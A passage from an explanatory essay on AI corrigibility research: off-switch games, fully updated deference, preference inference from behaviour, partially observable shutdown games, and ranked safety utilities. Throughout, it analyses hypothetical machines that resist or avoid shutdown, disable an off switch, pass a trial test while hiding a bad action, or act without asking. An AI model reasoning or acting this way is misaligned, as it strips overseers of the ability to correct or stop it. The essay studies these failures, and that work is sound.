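- **A way round the button.** The machine can reach the risky outcome by a path on which nobody can order a shutdown. The faulty machine takes it, since on the ordinary path someone might press the button by mistake.
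- **A large reward for shutting down.** If shutting down earns 100, the faulty machine no longer avoids the button, but the correct machine seeks it out too and does nothing useful.
- **Exact compensation.** The machine receives whatever it would have expected to earn by continuing. If avoiding the button costs 0.01, this works. If avoiding the button gains 0.01, perhaps because the machine can reuse the parts, the faulty machine avoids it.

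Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a test for faulty models, in which the machine obeys for a trial period and checks how well it predicts the human's orders. If its predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. Carey imagines a machine that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test and then performs the bad action every time. The statistician who never thought of counting changes between heads and tails would make the same kind of mistake.

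Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even if the programmers got the goal, the prior or the list of actions wrong. The rest of the system should have no reason to remove this module and a slight reason to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one. The module would still be a premise, but the designers would have much less to check than with a complete model of human preferences.

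### Fully updated deference

In the Off-Switch Game, the machine can learn about U only by leaving the human in control of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this an important limitation, because a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, calls this the problem of **fully updated deference**.

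Suppose a machine thinks people want either A or B, and considers the two equally likely. It can achieve 100 units of value by pursuing the right goal and none by pursuing the wrong one. If it lets people switch it off, they will achieve 60 units by themselves, whichever goal is right.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess A or B | 50 |
| Let people switch it off | 60 |
| Stay on, find out which is right at a cost of 5, then pursue it | 95 |

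The machine would rather be switched off than guess, but it would most prefer to stay on and learn. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has no reason to defer to them. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to protect itself from being switched off even while it is still uncertain.

People need the off switch most when the machine's model is wrong, but the machine uses that same model to decide whether to leave the switch working. If the model is right and people do want A or B, deference is unnecessary, because the machine's plan gets them 95 and switching it off would get them only 60. Suppose instead they want C, and the best outcome for A or B is worthless to them. The machine's calculation is the same, so it resists being switched off just as firmly.

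*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about this between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Russell answered that a machine could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a prior probability of zero, which they should never do. With a broad prior, it would stay uncertain, act cautiously and ask permission. He said that with an error of 0.1%, people might lose only 0.1% of what a perfect machine could achieve, and would probably still be far better off than working alone. He thought the argument for asking permission also applies to continued observation, unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

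Yudkowsky replied that the machine can stop learning without being certain. It stops when it no longer expects useful evidence, and then acts on the average of the possibilities that remain. He believes that any learning rule people currently know how to state would leave that average far from human values. He argued that even a machine with a perfect rule would do the right thing without letting people edit it. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the central question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

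Russell is right that a broad prior can make a difference. Suppose that after all its research the machine is 90% sure of A but still gives C a probability of 10%, and that pursuing A would be worth −1,000 if people want C. Pursuing A is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the machine would rather let people switch it off, which is worth 60. This requires the machine to have C on its list of possible goals, give it enough probability, and correctly estimate the damage A would do if people want C. Yudkowsky didn't prove that every rule people can state would fail, but Russell doesn't supply a prior that works in his reply. A broad prior also helps only if evidence can distinguish the right goal from the wrong ones.

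### The same actions, opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goal. They describe a person by a goal R and a **planner** p, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

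Suppose that Alice always books the cheapest hotel. At least three descriptions fit:

| Alice's goal | Her planner | What a helpful machine would book |
|---|---|---|
| To save money | Chooses the best option for her goal | The cheapest hotel |
| To spend as much as possible | Chooses the worst option for her goal | The most expensive hotel |
| None | Books the cheapest hotel out of habit | Anything |

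The second description reverses both the goal and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out. For any goal, there is a planner that produces Alice's actual behaviour, because a planner can ignore the goal.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is just more behaviour. If she says that she wants to save money, then under the second description this is one more bad choice. Every observation is equally likely under all three descriptions, so by Bayes' rule their relative probabilities never change. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares them to two theories of physics that always make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, but a machine meant to help Alice has to know which goal is hers.

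Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor does not rule out the strange descriptions. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Solomonoff did. Running a description's planner on its goal produces the behaviour, so no description can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The habit description is hardly longer than that program, since it only adds a goal that values everything equally, so it is among the simplest available. A realistic account of Alice has to distinguish the choices that reflect what she wants from those that are mistakes, and they argue that this makes it longer.

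Simplicity can't reliably distinguish a goal from its opposite either. A short program turns a goal and planner into their opposites, and the same program turns them back, so the two descriptions have similar lengths and either may be shorter. If the machine gives them equal weight, the two goals cancel out and every action has an expected value of zero. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that these results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, because someone could design a language in which the true description is a single character. The choice of universal machine caused the same problem for AIXI.

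Nobody who knew Alice would think she was trying to overspend. People often agree about when someone is acting against their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share **normative assumptions**, which are assumptions about goals or planners that nobody could deduce from behaviour alone. Designers can build some of these into a machine, but the machine can't then test them by watching people, because it needs them to interpret what it sees.

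The Off-Switch Game already contains an assumption of this kind, that the human tends to approve what is good for her. If Alice approved only hotels she would dislike, asking her would be worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8 in the first hotel example, compared with 10 for booking without asking. A machine that believed this about her would have good reason to disable its off switch.

### Learning how people go wrong

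Many methods for inferring goals assume that people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often but not always. This works badly when someone repeatedly makes the same mistake. Suppose Alice wants to give up chocolate but buys it ten evenings in a row. If the machine assumes she chooses what she prefers 73% of the time, each purchase multiplies the odds that she prefers having chocolate by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. After ten evenings, the odds have grown by a factor of about 21,000.

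Owain Evans and colleagues address this by adding particular biases to the model, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferring the biases together with the preferences. A machine that allows for short-sightedness can infer that Alice may be buying the chocolate because it is in front of her. This works only if the designers have included the right bias in the model.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes an attempt to do without a list. The researchers trained an adjustable planner to imitate how a person plans, then used it to infer what the person wanted. This sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the trainable planner was only approximate, and using it instead of an exact one lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines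 would need to combine learning from data with known facts about human biases.

Improving trainable planners could reduce that loss of accuracy, but it wouldn't remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that work on learned planners assumes either that people are close to noisily rational or that the machine can train on examples of how a planner behaves with a known goal. In the second case, someone has to know the goals in those examples.

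Designers can also ask how much harm a wrong assumption would do. In the second hotel example, suppose Rob assumes Alice's answers are never misleading, but 2% of them are. Rob asks first and gets 39.68 instead of the 40 from booking outright, a loss of 0.32. If Rob assumes a rate of 5% and the true rate is zero, Rob books without asking and gets 0.5 less than asking would have given. Errors of this size hardly matter here, so Rob doesn't need an exact model of Alice's reliability.

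This is useful for deciding which assumptions need the most care, and it makes the theorem about opposite goals less alarming for small errors. But Carey's faulty formula differs from the correct one by a single sign, and that sign changes the value of the risky option from −50 to 54. To measure sensitivity, the designers must also choose which errors to consider and which goal to measure the loss against. If they never consider that the sign could be wrong, their measurements won't reveal the danger.

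### When the human sees less

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) lets each side have private information. In the paper's example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. An AI assistant writes code to delete the files. The code is equally likely to be of an older or a newer type, and only the assistant knows which.

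| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can raise this by running older code immediately and asking only about newer code. She then knows that a question means newer code, so she still approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it shares her goal and she is perfectly rational.

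Giving her more information can make the assistant ask less. In a second version of the game there are three operating systems and two types of code, and all six combinations are equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

When she can see only the first digit of the version, the assistant does best by always asking. She approves on version 2.0, and the average is 1. When she can see the whole number, always asking gives an average of 7/6. But the assistant does better by running type A without asking, so that she knows the code is type B when it asks. She then refuses only on version 1.0, and the average rises to 4/3.

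If the assistant could tell her everything it knew, it could always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that a limited increase in what it can tell her may make it defer less.

In these examples the assistant avoids the off switch for Alice's benefit, at least as measured by the payoffs in the table. Garber and colleagues point out that such a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. Neither player can question the payoffs or the structure of the game. The model also leaves out any burden on Alice of answering. In the second hotel example, Rob gains only 0.5 by asking, so if answering lowered Alice's payoff by more than that, it would be better to book without asking.

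### Ranked values

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first posted in 2025, gives up the idea that deference should follow from uncertainty. The machine instead has five separate utilities, in order of priority:

1. Defer to the human by waiting for approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The machine maximises a weighted sum of the five utilities, with weights far enough apart that lower priorities can't outweigh higher ones. For example, if the task utility runs from −1 to 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions in the simplest case. Deference scores 1 for waiting and −1 for anything else, so acting without approval lowers the sum by 2 × 7 = 14. As long as waiting leaves the switch working, the last three utilities can add back at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, so the machine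 waits however good the action looks.

Nayebi proves that such a machine meets the conditions for corrigibility in a single round of the partially observed game, whatever each side knows. If the machine makes errors in learning its utilities and in planning, its chance of breaking a safety condition is at most proportional to the size of those errors. In a version with many rounds, any agents the machine creates must inherit the same utilities, much as a tiling agent passes on its own features.

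This design handles Carey's sign error well if the error is in the fifth utility. The machine would then propose bad actions but still wait for approval, because the proof depends only on the limits on the task utility, not its accuracy. A sign error in the first utility would be disastrous, since the machine would then prefer not to wait. The designers still have less to get right than a complete account of human preferences, and the first utility is simple enough to check carefully.

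Waiting for approval doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi shows that a corrigible machine can do more harm than good and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. To guarantee a benefit in the single-round game, Nayebi assumes that the human always refuses an action that, given what she knows, looks worse than shutting down, and that shutting down at the start does no harm on average. The guarantee for many rounds also requires the task utility to stay very high in every safe course of events, a condition few real tasks could meet.

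The machine takes the five utilities and their order as fixed. It can revise its beliefs about the world and, if it learns its utilities, its estimates of them. But the fourth utility includes a penalty for actions that change the list or its weights, which makes it harder for the machine to persuade itself, or anyone else, to abandon safety. The penalty would also protect a list that the designers had put in the wrong order, so people would have to notice the mistake themselves and use the off switch.
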